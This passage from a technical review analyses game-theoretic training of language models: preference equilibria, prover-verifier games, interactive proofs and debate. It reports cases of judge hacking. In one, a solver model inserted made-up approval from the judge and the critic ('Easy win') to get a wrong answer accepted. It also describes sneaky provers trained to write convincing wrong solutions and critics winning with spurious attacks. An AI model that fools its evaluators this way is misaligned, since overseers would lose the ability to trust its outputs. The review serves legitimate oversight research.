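They measured exploitability directly in two small settings. In rock-paper-scissors with $\alpha=0.01$, exploitability sometimes rose during training under all three methods they tested, including Nash Prox and EGPO. In games with 100 actions and a neural-network policy, Nash Prox did best, and EGPO's trial step was not enough to stabilize training. Online direct preference optimization (DPO) diverged. DPO trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model but still assumes Bradley–Terry preferences.

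### COMAL in the three-answer game

Liu and colleagues ran five methods on the three-answer game from the same starting policy, with enough samples per update to make noise negligible:

- **Iterative DPO** jumped between policies that gave almost only one answer. Each round made the current favorite nearly certain, and the next round's comparisons then favored the answer that beats it.
- **Iterative IPO** circled outward. IPO is a relative of DPO that does not assume Bradley–Terry preferences, and in this game its exact updates are the same as multiplicative weights.
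- **SPPO** behaved almost identically.
- **INPO** converged, but to the regularized equilibrium, so its exploitability stopped falling.
- **COMAL** moved its reference 200 times, once every 25 updates. After 5,000 updates its exploitability was roughly $10^{-11}$.

This experiment isolates the update rule well because its equilibrium is known and it uses no network. It also matches the theory closely because the equilibrium gives all three answers positive probability.

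### COMAL on language models

Liu and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B on about 60,000 instructions, split into six parts. In each iteration, the model wrote five responses to every instruction in one part, and an automated judge picked the best and worst to train on. The iterative methods ran for 18 iterations, or three passes through the data, and COMAL updated its reference after each pass. The same judge compared the trained models on instructions from AlpacaEval, a standard benchmark. A third experiment used the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, a different judge and up to 42 iterations.

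The table shows how often COMAL's responses won.

| Opponent | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2-1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model before preference training | 90.4% | 90.7% | 74.5% |
| DPO, one pass | 78.6% | 79.5% | 70.6% |
| IPO, one pass | 78.4% | 78.6% | 68.8% |
| Iterative IPO | 60.2% | 56.9% | 55.9% |
| Iterative IPO, stronger penalty | 63.0% | Not run | Not run |
| INPO | 64.2% | 57.9% | 51.3% |
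| INPO, stronger penalty | 86.1% | Not run | 55.2% |

COMAL beat every rival, but it won more than 60% of comparisons against each of them only on Llama. The two larger experiments compared COMAL's last checkpoint with the best checkpoints of iterative IPO and INPO with the weaker penalty. The last column compares the best checkpoints of all methods. When Liu and colleagues compared the last checkpoints of the 1.5B models instead, COMAL's win rate against INPO rose from 51.3% to 56.8%.

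On Llama, iterative IPO and INPO deteriorated rapidly from the seventh iteration unless the penalty was 50 times stronger, which also limited how much they improved. COMAL used the weak penalty for six iterations and the strong one for the remaining 12. No other method in the table used that schedule, so the effect of moving the reference can't be separated from the effect of changing the penalty in the Llama results. The Qwen2.5 comparison isolates the effect of moving the reference better because every method kept the same penalty throughout, and COMAL's lead over the iterative methods was smaller there.

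### A judge that cannot produce a circle

The judge in the two larger experiments averages the predictions of two Bradley–Terry reward models. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the differences between the scores that the two models give to a pair of responses. Since $1-\sigma(d_2)=\sigma(-d_2)$,

$$\tfrac12\sigma(d_1)+\tfrac12\sigma(d_2)>\tfrac12\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad d_1+d_2>0$$

The judge therefore always favors the response with the higher total score, so its preferences can't form a cycle. A mixture with unequal weights can produce a cycle. Liu and colleagues used equal weights in their experiments, but they give an example with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 in which A beats B and B beats C about 51% of the time each, and C beats A about 54% of the time.

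In the Llama and Qwen2.5 experiments, the only equilibrium, unless there is a tie, is to always give the highest-scoring response to each instruction. This equilibrium leaves out responses the initial model can produce, so COMAL's convergence theorem does not apply. With exact updates and small enough steps, even plain multiplicative weights would converge in this game. Circular preferences therefore cannot explain why iterative IPO deteriorated on Llama. Liu and colleagues suggest that Llama's extensive earlier training made it harder to update further.

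The 1.5B experiment used a judge that reads both responses together, so its preferences could be circular. COMAL's lead over INPO was smallest in this experiment, with a win rate of 51.3%. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, which gives a win rate near 50% a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so this result is not clearly different from 50%.

The training also differs from the update rule in the theory. The weak penalty of 0.002 corresponds to $\eta=500$. If one response had a win rate 10 percentage points higher than another, an exact update would multiply the odds of producing it rather than the other by $e^{50}$. A network trained for one pass on 10,000 instructions makes only part of that change, and how much depends on the learning rate and the data. Eighteen such iterations therefore cannot be converted into a number of loops in the three-answer game.

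### Why a win-rate table does not measure exploitability

Exploitability depends on the strongest possible opponent, but a table of win rates covers only trained opponents, which may not include the strongest one. In the three-answer game, always answering $c$ beats the starting policy 64% of the time and "always $b$" 90% of the time, but loses to "always $a$" 80% of the time.

A table can still prove that a policy is far from equilibrium. If an opponent beats a policy in a fraction $w$ of comparisons, the policy's exploitability is at least $2w-1$. On Llama, INPO lost 64.2% of its comparisons with COMAL, so its exploitability under that judge was at least about 0.28. COMAL lost to none of its rivals, so the table gives neither a positive lower bound nor an upper bound on its exploitability.

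Even an opponent trained to beat one particular policy may be weak. Munos and colleagues trained summarization models with several methods and had another language model, PaLM 2 Large, compare them. One model was trained only to beat their shared starting model. It beat that model in 94.3% of comparisons, while a model trained through self-play did so in 98.3%. The penalty or the difference between the training and evaluation judges may explain part of this gap, but the first model was clearly not the strongest opponent available. It also won only 14.8% of comparisons with a model trained by RLHF.

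The choice of judge also affects the rankings. Liu and colleagues ran the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard benchmarks with GPT-4 as the judge, and COMAL scored higher than iterative IPO in only one of the four comparisons, on AlpacaEval with Llama. These benchmarks compare each model with a fixed opponent, which is not what COMAL optimizes, but the results suggest that COMAL's lead depends partly on using the same judge in training and testing.

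Zhou and colleagues also used the same judge for training and evaluation. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with six methods, each for 10 epochs, and compared the two best checkpoints from each method. EGPO won 77% of comparisons with the reference model and 51% to 53% of those with MPO, the method that came closest to it.

Tiapkin and colleagues used a larger judge for testing than for training. Their 4-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with Nash Prox beat online IPO 56.3% of the time and online DPO 53.4% of the time. Online DPO, which diverged in their synthetic games, beat online IPO 52.8% of the time, so diverging in a small circular game did not predict failure on language. The team left Nash-MD and EGPO out of this comparison because the available implementations were too slow.

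In about 40% of the comparisons in that experiment, the judge picked a different response when the two swapped places. Tiapkin and colleagues excluded those cases. Counting them as ties would have made the lead over online IPO about 54% to 46%. Order effects also matter for the theory, because the game is zero-sum only if the probabilities of preferring $y$ to $y'$ and $y'$ to $y$ add up to one. Averaging the judgments over both orders restores this property.

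All these judges are trained models, so an equilibrium under one of them reflects its errors. Learning human preferences during training is harder than playing against a fixed judge. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that theoretical results for that setting are comparatively scarce, and that one earlier method with a regret guarantee needs a procedure that can solve minimax problems.

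### Evidence of circles in real comparisons

Munos and colleagues note that researchers have long debated whether individual people have circular preferences, and several of these papers cite a 1954 study by Kenneth May as evidence that groups do. How often circular preferences occur in the comparisons used to train language models matters more here, because plain self-play has no circle to follow if one response beats all the others.

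Published win rates between trained models contain few clear cycles. In the summarization results of Munos and colleagues, the RLHF model beats the self-play model 51.1% of the time, the self-play model beats an averaged policy 51.2% of the time, and the averaged policy beats the RLHF model 51.0% of the time. With margins this small, the cycle may be noise. One of the Nash-MD models beats every other model in the table.

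Zhou and colleagues describe their judge as non-transitive because MPO did worse than Nash-MD against the reference model but beat Nash-MD directly. MPO beat both Nash-MD and the reference model, however, so these results do not form a cycle. Their whole table is consistent with a single ranking, with EGPO first and the reference model last.

A cycle among models, where A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, is also only indirect evidence that preferences between individual responses are cyclic. Three dice can form such a cycle even though the higher number wins every roll, and three policies can do the same even when a single score ranks all their responses.

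More direct evidence comes from asking one language model to compare the same items repeatedly. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that the combined choices can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, and represents them as a mixture of several consistent rankings. On this account, a judge model can behave like a divided population, so a language model trained against the judge's combined choices could face a circular game even if the judge follows a consistent ranking each time.

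## Experiments with jointly trained provers and verifiers

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues trained a small verifier and a prover with helpful and sneaky roles in a game, using two models from the GPT-4 family. The verifier had received about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute, and the two trained on separate halves of the math problems. In each round, the verifier trained on solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds. It then stayed fixed while the prover trained by reinforcement learning.

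In the main run, a round ended when the sneaky role's incorrect solutions scored as high as the helpful role's correct ones. Both models then restarted from their original weights, and only the verifier's training data changed.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Within each round, verifier scores rose steadily for both roles. The helpful role's accuracy also rose at first but fell near the end, possibly because the two roles shared one set of weights. Over successive rounds, the sneaky role needed more training steps to find convincing incorrect solutions.

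Kirchner and colleagues then attacked each round's verifier with new provers trained only to mislead it, using three different rewards. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack on verifiers from after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 steps. When it had a thousandth, two of the three attacks kept succeeding until round 4. A new attacker is a rough substitute for a best response, so these results are better evidence of progress than the training curves. However, the researchers had chosen the mix of old and new solutions for the smaller verifier based on whether robustness rose over the rounds, so part of the trend may reflect that choice.

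Training also depended on the size gap between the prover and the verifier. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the prover wrote repetitive filler. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust.

The equilibrium theorem assumes that every solution that fits the prover's role earns a higher reward than every solution that does not. The reward function that performed best in training violates this assumption. It gave −1 to any solution with a below-average verifier score, whether or not the solution was correct. A solution with an above-average score received that score if it fit the role and the negative of that score if it did not. A helpful prover could therefore receive −0.5 for a wrong solution with an above-average score of 0.5, but −1 for a correct solution with a below-average score.

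Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that essentially satisfies the assumption, and so gives the game the right equilibrium, but it trained worse. The number of steps the sneaky role needed fell from round 1 to round 3 and began to rise only from round 5. They attribute this to the two roles quickly adopting different writing styles, so that the verifier could learn to recognize the style instead of the errors. Late in training, a very small classifier could still tell the roles apart under this reward, but not under the one that trained better. The comparison is only suggestive, because they may not have tuned this reward as well.

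Training provers to write legible solutions made them less accurate. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report 60% accuracy for the helpful prover, compared with 80% for a prover trained only to be correct. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the game improved accuracy half as much as correctness-only training did. However, people given 45 seconds per solution judged the helpful prover's work as well as they had judged the original model's, but made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from correctness-only training.

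This loss of accuracy is not evidence of cycling, because the reward penalizes correct solutions that the verifier rates as unconvincing, and a prover could therefore lose accuracy even if training converged.

### Restarting every model from its base

Kim and Lee avoided most of the accuracy loss by splitting the prover's job between two models, a solver and a translator. They first trained the solver for correctness and froze it. The translator then rewrote the solver's work in a form that was easier to check. It had to keep the solver's answer in its faithful role, while in its sneaky role it was given the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one.

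The solver and translator were versions of Llama-2-7b-chat, and the verifier was the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. Training ran for eight rounds, with 8,000 problems for each side. Kim and Lee also reproduced the ordinary game with the same models.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
| --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Faithful translator | 56.9% |
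| Prover from the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The ordinary game stopped in round 4 because the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores. OpenAI describes training as complete at that point, but this helpful prover got fewer than a quarter of the problems right. Kim and Lee note that it could not reason before writing its proof, which may partly explain its low accuracy.

The translator's accuracy follows almost directly from its task, since it kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. It is less clear whether its solutions are easier to check, because Kim and Lee did not test them on people. In their published example, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. The faithful translator's solution from round 8 is shorter than the one from before training. It calculates 42 and 126, then answers 168 without showing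 the addition. The sneaky translator's solution has the same two steps but answers 126, so the missing addition is the step that separates the right answer from the wrong one.

Like Kirchner and colleagues, Kim and Lee restarted every trained model from its base weights in each round, so the parameters cannot spiral outward over many rounds. Restarting also erases the extreme log-odds that make a multiplicative-weights player slow to change its strategy near the border. Within each phase, one player trains against a fixed opponent, which is ordinary optimization.

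But strategies can still cycle from one round to the next. Suppose the sneaky prover can use two tricks and the verifier has only enough capacity to detect one. If the verifier trains only on the latest solutions, it learns to detect the latest trick, the prover switches to the other, and they alternate forever, even if the weights are restarted.

Training on stored solutions from earlier rounds can break the loop if the verifier is large enough to learn to detect both tricks. Kirchner and colleagues gave all earlier rounds equal shares of the training data. Kim and Lee weighted round $i$ by $2^i$, so the newest round always has slightly more than half the weight, and a round from five rounds earlier has about 1.6%. With these weights, a verifier that can detect only one trick would always learn to detect the newest, and the loop would continue. With equal shares, it would learn to detect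 the more common trick, as in fictitious play. The current verifier would keep switching between tricks even as the long-run frequencies evened out.

Kim and Lee found that the sneaky translator needed more steps in round 2 than in round 1. They plotted only those two rounds, so their plot could not show a loop, which takes at least three rounds to become visible.

### A verifier that asks questions

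In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) introduced a protocol in which the verifier questions the prover over several turns before deciding. They first tested it on pairs of small graphs, where the verifier had to decide whether the two graphs were the same apart from their node labels. The verifier's network was too shallow to settle some pairs alone. Both players learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, for 5,000 steps with each of ten random seeds.

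The verifier learned to classify the pairs nearly perfectly with the prover's help. It can do this by picking a random node in one graph and asking the prover for the matching node in the other. Accuracy did not improve in a version where only the prover could send a message, which rules out this strategy, or in versions with two provers, which make it harder to learn. With the same learning algorithm, training therefore succeeded or failed depending on who could send messages.

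The second task was to decide whether a Python program was correct. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug. GPT-4o was the prover and GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. Both trained for eight rounds of expert iteration, which fine-tunes each player on the transcripts where it earned a reward. As in the two math experiments, each round started from the original models and reused earlier data. The question-and-answer protocol improved accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone.

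The verifier drifted toward rejecting everything when it trained alone and when two provers argued opposite sides. Expert iteration kept only the transcripts where the verdict was right, which did not correct an existing bias. For example, a verifier that accepts 20% of programs regardless of quality will also have accepted 20% of the programs in the transcripts that are kept, although half of all the programs are correct. Hammond and Adam-Day suspect that debate made the bias worse because pointing to one bug is easier than defending a whole program.

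They countered the drift by replacing the verifier's verdict with the true label in a share of the transcripts that started at 80% and fell to zero. Average accuracy rose for some protocols and fell for others, but in every protocol the verifier got fewer programs wrong in all ten attempts. The original failure was a collapse caused by the selection of training data, and it also occurred in a verifier with no opponent.

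### Prover-estimator debate on reading comprehension

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate, the protocol for which Brown-Cohen and colleagues had proved an equilibrium theorem. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. A stronger language model replaced the human judge. It judged the last subclaim several times, and the majority verdict counted.

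Both players started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The schedule followed the advice to keep the estimator close to its best response:

- The estimator trained in every iteration to minimize the squared difference between its probabilities and the stronger model's labels.
- The prover trained in every fifth iteration with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares the rewards of several attempts at the same task. Its reward favored subclaims where the estimator was wrong and debates that led to correct answers. It also paid a KL penalty for moving away from the original model.

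Over a run of up to 100 iterations, estimator accuracy stayed around 0.6 with no upward trend. The prover's KL divergence from its starting policy remained almost flat, and its average reward was mostly negative. When Guan and Hou repeated the experiment with 3B and 8B Llama models, the estimator's error still fluctuated heavily, and the prover's reward hovered near zero. In a sample debate from the 3B model, the subclaims drifted away from the original claim, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level.

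Guan and Hou conclude that equilibrium incentives do not reliably produce equilibria that gradient training can learn. They also argue that this failure is structural rather than a result of small scale, but their results give little support for that stronger conclusion.

The prover was updated once every five iterations, so it had only about 20 updates in the 1B run. The 8B run took four days and reached 120 iterations, or about 24 prover updates. By comparison, the provers in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment trained for thousands of steps in a round. A player that hardly changes has received a weak learning signal or too little training. This is different from cycling, which requires a player to respond to its opponent.

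The interaction between the two players also can't explain why the estimator failed to improve. The prover barely changed, so the estimator was learning from a nearly fixed source of subclaims, which is close to ordinary supervised learning.

Noisy labels may explain part of it. Guan and Hou report that the rewards were only weakly correlated with correctness. If, for example, 30% of the labels were wrong, an estimator that was right 75% of the time would agree with only 60% of the labels. The larger models trained with the same kind of labels, so their failure does not rule out this explanation.

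The trained game also differed from the theorem's zero-sum game, in which the estimator acts to reduce the prover's payoff. The trained estimator instead minimized its own prediction error. Debates were shallow to save computation, and many subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, so the theorem's stability condition probably failed too.

Guan and Hou go further in their abstract, where they describe agents converging to strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses. That is hard to reconcile with a prover that stayed near its starting policy and mostly earned negative rewards.

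Their proposals for future work include the controls needed to test a structural explanation: cleaning up the labels, training the estimator separately until it is well calibrated, and freezing it before resuming joint training. If the prover cannot learn even against a frozen, calibrated estimator, the problem is not the two-player dynamics. If it learns against the frozen estimator but fails once the estimator starts training again, the case for a mismatch between incentives and learning is much stronger.

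### Training with mostly shared interests

Many developers train a generator and a verifier together without rewarding either for misleading the other. In *RL Tango* (2025), the generator received a reward for correct answers and a smaller one for reasoning steps that the verifier approved. The verifier received a reward for correctly judging whether the final answer was right. Both were 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. The verifier first trained alone for 40 steps, and then the generator took three training steps for each verifier step. After 200 generator training steps, average accuracy on five math benchmarks was 46.1%, compared with 37.0% for a generator trained without the verifier.

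A small calculation shows why such a setup should rotate less. With one parameter per player, the Jacobian and its eigenvalues are

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}a&c\\ d&b\end{pmatrix},\qquad \lambda=\frac{a+b}{2}\pm\sqrt{\frac{(a-b)^2}{4}+cd}$$

Here $c$ measures how much the verifier's parameter affects the generator's gradient, and $d$ measures the reverse. Rotation requires $cd$ to be sufficiently negative. If the generator's reward comes entirely from an answer key, $c$ is zero and there is no rotation, however strongly the generator affects the verifier. *RL Tango* reduced the weight on the verifier's approval from 0.1 to 0.001 during training, so by the end the verifier barely affected the generator. Its steady training is therefore weak evidence about games where each player depends heavily on the other.

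In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed that dependence completely. They trained one model to solve problems and judge its own solutions, using an answer key to determine the rewards for both tasks. The table shows average accuracy on six math benchmarks after 1,000 training steps.

| Training | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
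| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solving only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Judging only | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Both in every step | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| Alternating phases | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

Alternating phases beat mixed training at every model size. At 7B, however, about 90% of the 3.1-point advantage came from two small competition sets, AMC 2023 and AIME 2025. Neither task's reward depended on the other, so the result is about combining two tasks in one model rather than about a two-player game.

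Keeping the verifier fixed is not necessarily safer, because it can become inaccurate as the generator starts to produce different solutions. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), a frozen verifier made more errors as the generator changed, and performance fell on all five benchmarks. *$V_1$* (2026) reports better results when the verifier trained on the generator's current solutions than when it trained on solutions collected beforehand.

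Cooperative training can also collapse. Early in the *RL Tango* runs, most solutions were wrong, and the verifier soon learned to label every solution incorrect. If 80% of solutions are wrong, that label is right 80% of the time. Giving more weight to the rarer correct solutions fixed the problem. *CoVerRL* (2026), which replaces the answer key with a majority vote among the model's own answers, also balances correct and incorrect examples for its verifier.

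Reward inflation is another risk when one model is both generator and verifier, because an update can raise the generator's reward by making the verifier approve more often. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) uses labeled examples to counter this but found that they were not enough on their own, so it adds a penalty for approving items that should fail.

Cooperative training appears steadier than adversarial training, and its reported failures look like collapse rather than cycling. But most of the cooperative runs had an answer key to reward the generator directly, so the comparison is uneven. Higher accuracy also does not show that the verifier could resist a prover trained to mislead it. In the controlled comparison by Anil and colleagues, the cooperatively trained verifier accepted every false claim under attack.

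Training can also be useful when the two players have opposed interests. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), a policy learned to imitate expert answers while a critic learned to tell them apart, much as in a GAN. Training was unstable when the critic judged one answer at a time, because a critic can only guess when the policy is nearly perfect, which makes the policy's reward noisy. Training became more stable when the critic compared the policy's answer directly with the expert's and could declare a tie. The critic also trained on stored answers from earlier in training so that it would not forget them.

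On a puzzle where four numbers must be combined to make 24, this method reached 54.4% accuracy with a 1.5B model, compared with 57.7% for training with a true answer checker. The gap was wider on harder math problems, at 41.3% against 50.9%. The researchers chose the checkpoint with the best validation score, so these figures show that training reached a good policy at some point, but not that it converged to one.

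Proofs for such systems are still limited. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reports convergence for optimistic gradient steps with regularization, but leaves stability at scale for further study. *Interactive Critique-Revision Training for Reliable Structured LLM Generation* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, alternating updates of a generator and a verifier follow the game's underlying differential equation. That equation can have attracting loops, like those Hsieh and colleagues constructed, so the players may not reach an equilibrium.

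## Experiments with jointly trained debaters

Guan and Hou's prover and estimator hardly changed during training, so their experiment shows little about how two learning debaters affect each other. In other experiments the debaters did learn, including how to fool the judge.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first clear gain from training debaters jointly. Two copies of a Llama-3-8B model defended opposing answers to QuALITY questions. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, could see only the parts of the passage that the debaters quoted. Training the debaters with a variant of DPO raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent produced no such gain.

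The players had little chance to cycle in this experiment. The model generated training debates only twice, and each round of training restarted from the same initial weights and used all the data so far, so the opponent in the data changed only once. The debaters also seem to have gained little from answering each other. The judge was right 77% of the time when it read debates, and 75% of the time when it read speeches for both sides by models that never saw the other side's arguments.

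### Debate before a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues gave the players much more opportunity to adapt. Their policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, which solved contest problems as Alice and criticized the solutions as Bob. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the held-out problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level but soon overtook it.

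At every training step, about half the batch trained Alice and half trained Bob, and both halves updated the same weights. The updates were simultaneous, without the extra follower steps that Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend. The researchers compared debate with training on the judge's verdict alone and with training on an answer key.

| Source of Alice's reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
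| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge reads only Alice's solution | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads Bob's critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate's peak is really higher at 99.87%, but warn that this is overconfident because the calculation assumes repeated attempts at the same problem are independent. If the attempts carried only a quarter as much information, the probability would be about 93%. Their method of picking peaks may also favor debate slightly, because they took the best point of each run, and a run that stays near its top for longer has more chances of a lucky measurement.

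With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak, but without one, it fell after the peak while Alice's reward kept rising. This stability matters more than the 2 extra points when there is no answer key for choosing a checkpoint.

To measure judge hacking, Kenton and colleagues tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth. The MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The table shows three invented judges, each judging 70 correct and 30 incorrect solutions.

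| Correct solutions accepted | Incorrect solutions accepted | Alice's average reward | MCC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 63 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 69 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| 7 of 70 | 2 of 30 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Alice has fooled the second judge and Bob has fooled the third, and the MCC is low in both cases. In the real runs, the MCC fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

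Without a critic, Alice began to hack blatantly by inserting comments that imitated the judge or Bob. About 90% of its solutions did this by 30% of the way through training. In one published example, a secretary receives nine letters in order during the day and always types the top one on the pile. Letter 8 is finished by lunch, and the question asks how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. Alice assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 may already be finished or may arrive at any point in the afternoon. Alice's solution included made-up approval from Bob and the judge, ending in "Easy win", and the judge accepted it.

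With a critic, Alice stopped imitating the judge but still took shortcuts. Bob learned to point out skipped steps and to quibble about wording. In a published example from late in training, Bob explained in fewer than 100 words that Alice's supposed minimum was impossible because a cubic equation had only one real root there. The judge then ruled against Alice.

### What kept the game balanced

Kenton and colleagues made three choices relevant to stability: they limited the length of Bob's critiques, used a lower learning rate, and trained the critic alongside the solver.

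The length limit mattered most. In the preliminary runs without one, Bob won almost every debate and Alice's accuracy collapsed, according to Kenton and colleagues. They attribute Bob's advantage partly to the order of play, since Bob can tailor a critique to the solution, while Alice has to write a solution that withstands whatever critique follows. When Bob wins almost every time, nearly all of Alice's attempts at a problem earn a reward of about 0, so the rewards hardly distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

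The main runs limited the visible critique to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized any excess, but did not limit Bob's hidden reasoning. Accuracy was similar at all three limits. At 150 words, Bob used more bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game, though Alice's accuracy stayed stable.

The researchers also cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's for stability. A lower rate can make training look steadier without making it converge. In the $xy$ game, smaller simultaneous steps still lead away from the equilibrium, but so slowly that a developer might not notice in a short run.

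### Did training settle?

Two players can keep a steady win rate while both improve at the same speed, so Kenton and colleagues used cross-play to check whether the players were still changing. In a run with a 100-word limit, they matched each checkpoint of Alice against checkpoints of Bob from the same point in training, 5% of the run earlier, and 5% of the run later.

Later Alices did better than earlier ones against the same Bob for about the first 40% of the run. Bob showed progress for only about the first 25%. After about 40%, neither player showed consistent gains, and the researchers saw no clear cycling. Accuracy on held-out problems also leveled off at around 40%.

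This is good evidence that learning slowed down, but weaker evidence against cycles. Suppose Alice and Bob circle the equilibrium at a constant distance in the $xy$ game, where Alice's payoff is $xy$. If a full cycle takes more than 10% of the run, the Alice from 5% of the run after a given Bob never does worse against him than the Alice from 5% before. The table shows the later Alice's average advantage as a share of the largest payoff for any pair of checkpoints.

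| Length of a full cycle | Average advantage of the later Alice |
| --- | --- |
| 10% of the run | 0% |
| 20% of the run | 100% |
| The whole run | 31% |
| Four times the run | 8% |

A slow cycle would thus look like steady progress by both players, and a very slow or narrow one could be hidden by noise. Playing distant checkpoints against each other would distinguish a slow cycle from real progress. In a cycle, an Alice from half a cycle later would get exactly the opposite payoff against the same Bob, whereas an Alice that had improved would still beat old Bobs. The published comparison covers only checkpoints 5% apart, so it can rule out a strong cycle lasting about a fifth of the run, but not one lasting several times the run's length.

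The shared weights also make this experiment different from the two-player models in most of the theory. In the $xy$ game, if both players have to use the same number $w$, one player's gradient step subtracts $\eta w$ and the other's adds it. The steps cancel, so training stays wherever it starts, even though either player could gain by moving alone. With more parameters, training can cycle even when the weights are shared, as it did for the single policy in the three-answer preference game. A step that improves Bob's critiques may also change Alice's solutions, which Kenton and colleagues list as a limitation. They did not train the two roles with separate weights, which would have doubled the memory needed.

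Other runs varied the debaters' starting prompts. Training turned Bob into the same adversarial critic whether Bob was prompted to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions or to present the strongest case against Alice. When Alice was prompted to give convincing wrong answers, training overrode the prompt and accuracy recovered to a similar peak. The reward therefore seems to have shaped the outcome more than the starting prompt did, at least for Alice. With a weakened judge, a Bob prompted to mislead kept inventing errors until the end of training.

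Bob may have plateaued early because the judge did not reliably reward better critiques, rather than because the model had reached the limit of its ability or the players had reached an equilibrium. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze Alice and used the answer key to train Bob in two ways. Bob learned to classify solutions as correct or incorrect reasonably well, but improved only slowly when the reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's feedback was too noisy or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely.

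### When the critic has the last word

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of a concurrent experiment on debate training, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious attacks. The two experiments differ in many ways.

| | Gemini experiment | Concurrent experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems | Similar to the AIME contest | Harder levels of MATH, an easier set overall |
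| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same Qwen model |
| Critic's turns | One critique | One critique, or a critique and a final reply |
| Length limit | 50 to 150 visible words for the critic, with free hidden reasoning | 768 tokens for each turn, and the same for hidden reasoning |
| Judge during training | Stable | Rejected more and more correct solutions |

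In the concurrent experiment's longer protocol, the critic sometimes began by agreeing with the solution and then called it wrong in the final reply, when the solver could no longer answer. After about 50 training steps, the Llama judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected correct solutions. The Qwen judge became less accurate in the same way, but more slowly.

The solver could keep improving because its training depends on differences between rewards. A judge that accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones rejects most correct solutions, but they still receive four times as much reward on average as incorrect ones. The solver stops learning only when the critic wins so consistently that this difference disappears.

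The published curves come from a single random seed, so the accuracy gain could partly be luck. Kenton and colleagues think the Qwen model could already solve nearly all its problems at the start, which led the other team to weaken it by restricting its reasoning. The experiments differ in too many ways to show whether the word limit, the judge or the order of turns restrained Bob.

### Does the critic have to learn?

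In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues also tried frozen critics accessed through an API. These did no better than having no critic, and sometimes did worse, so the researchers concluded that the critic has to train alongside the solver.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, found little benefit from a stronger critic in an experiment that replaced training with selection. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge estimated the probability that the solution was right after reading each critique. "Best-of-$n$" means drawing $n$ solutions with replacement and keeping the one with the highest score. If $N$ solutions are ranked from worst to best, it picks the one with rank $i$ with probability

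$$\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With $N=50$ and $n=10$, the chosen solution is among the ten best 89% of the time. The critic's selection works the same way but favors critiques that lower the score. The researchers select critiques first and then choose among solutions by the resulting scores, so the solver is in effect a leader, and the critic responds to each solution.

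The experiments used 28 questions from three benchmarks. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding an unselected critique reduced this hacking on both programming problems and formal proofs. Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference to average accuracy, although sampling noise would have hidden small effects. In a follow-up analysis, extra critiques helped mainly when the researchers averaged the judge's scores over them, and much less when they searched for the harshest critique.

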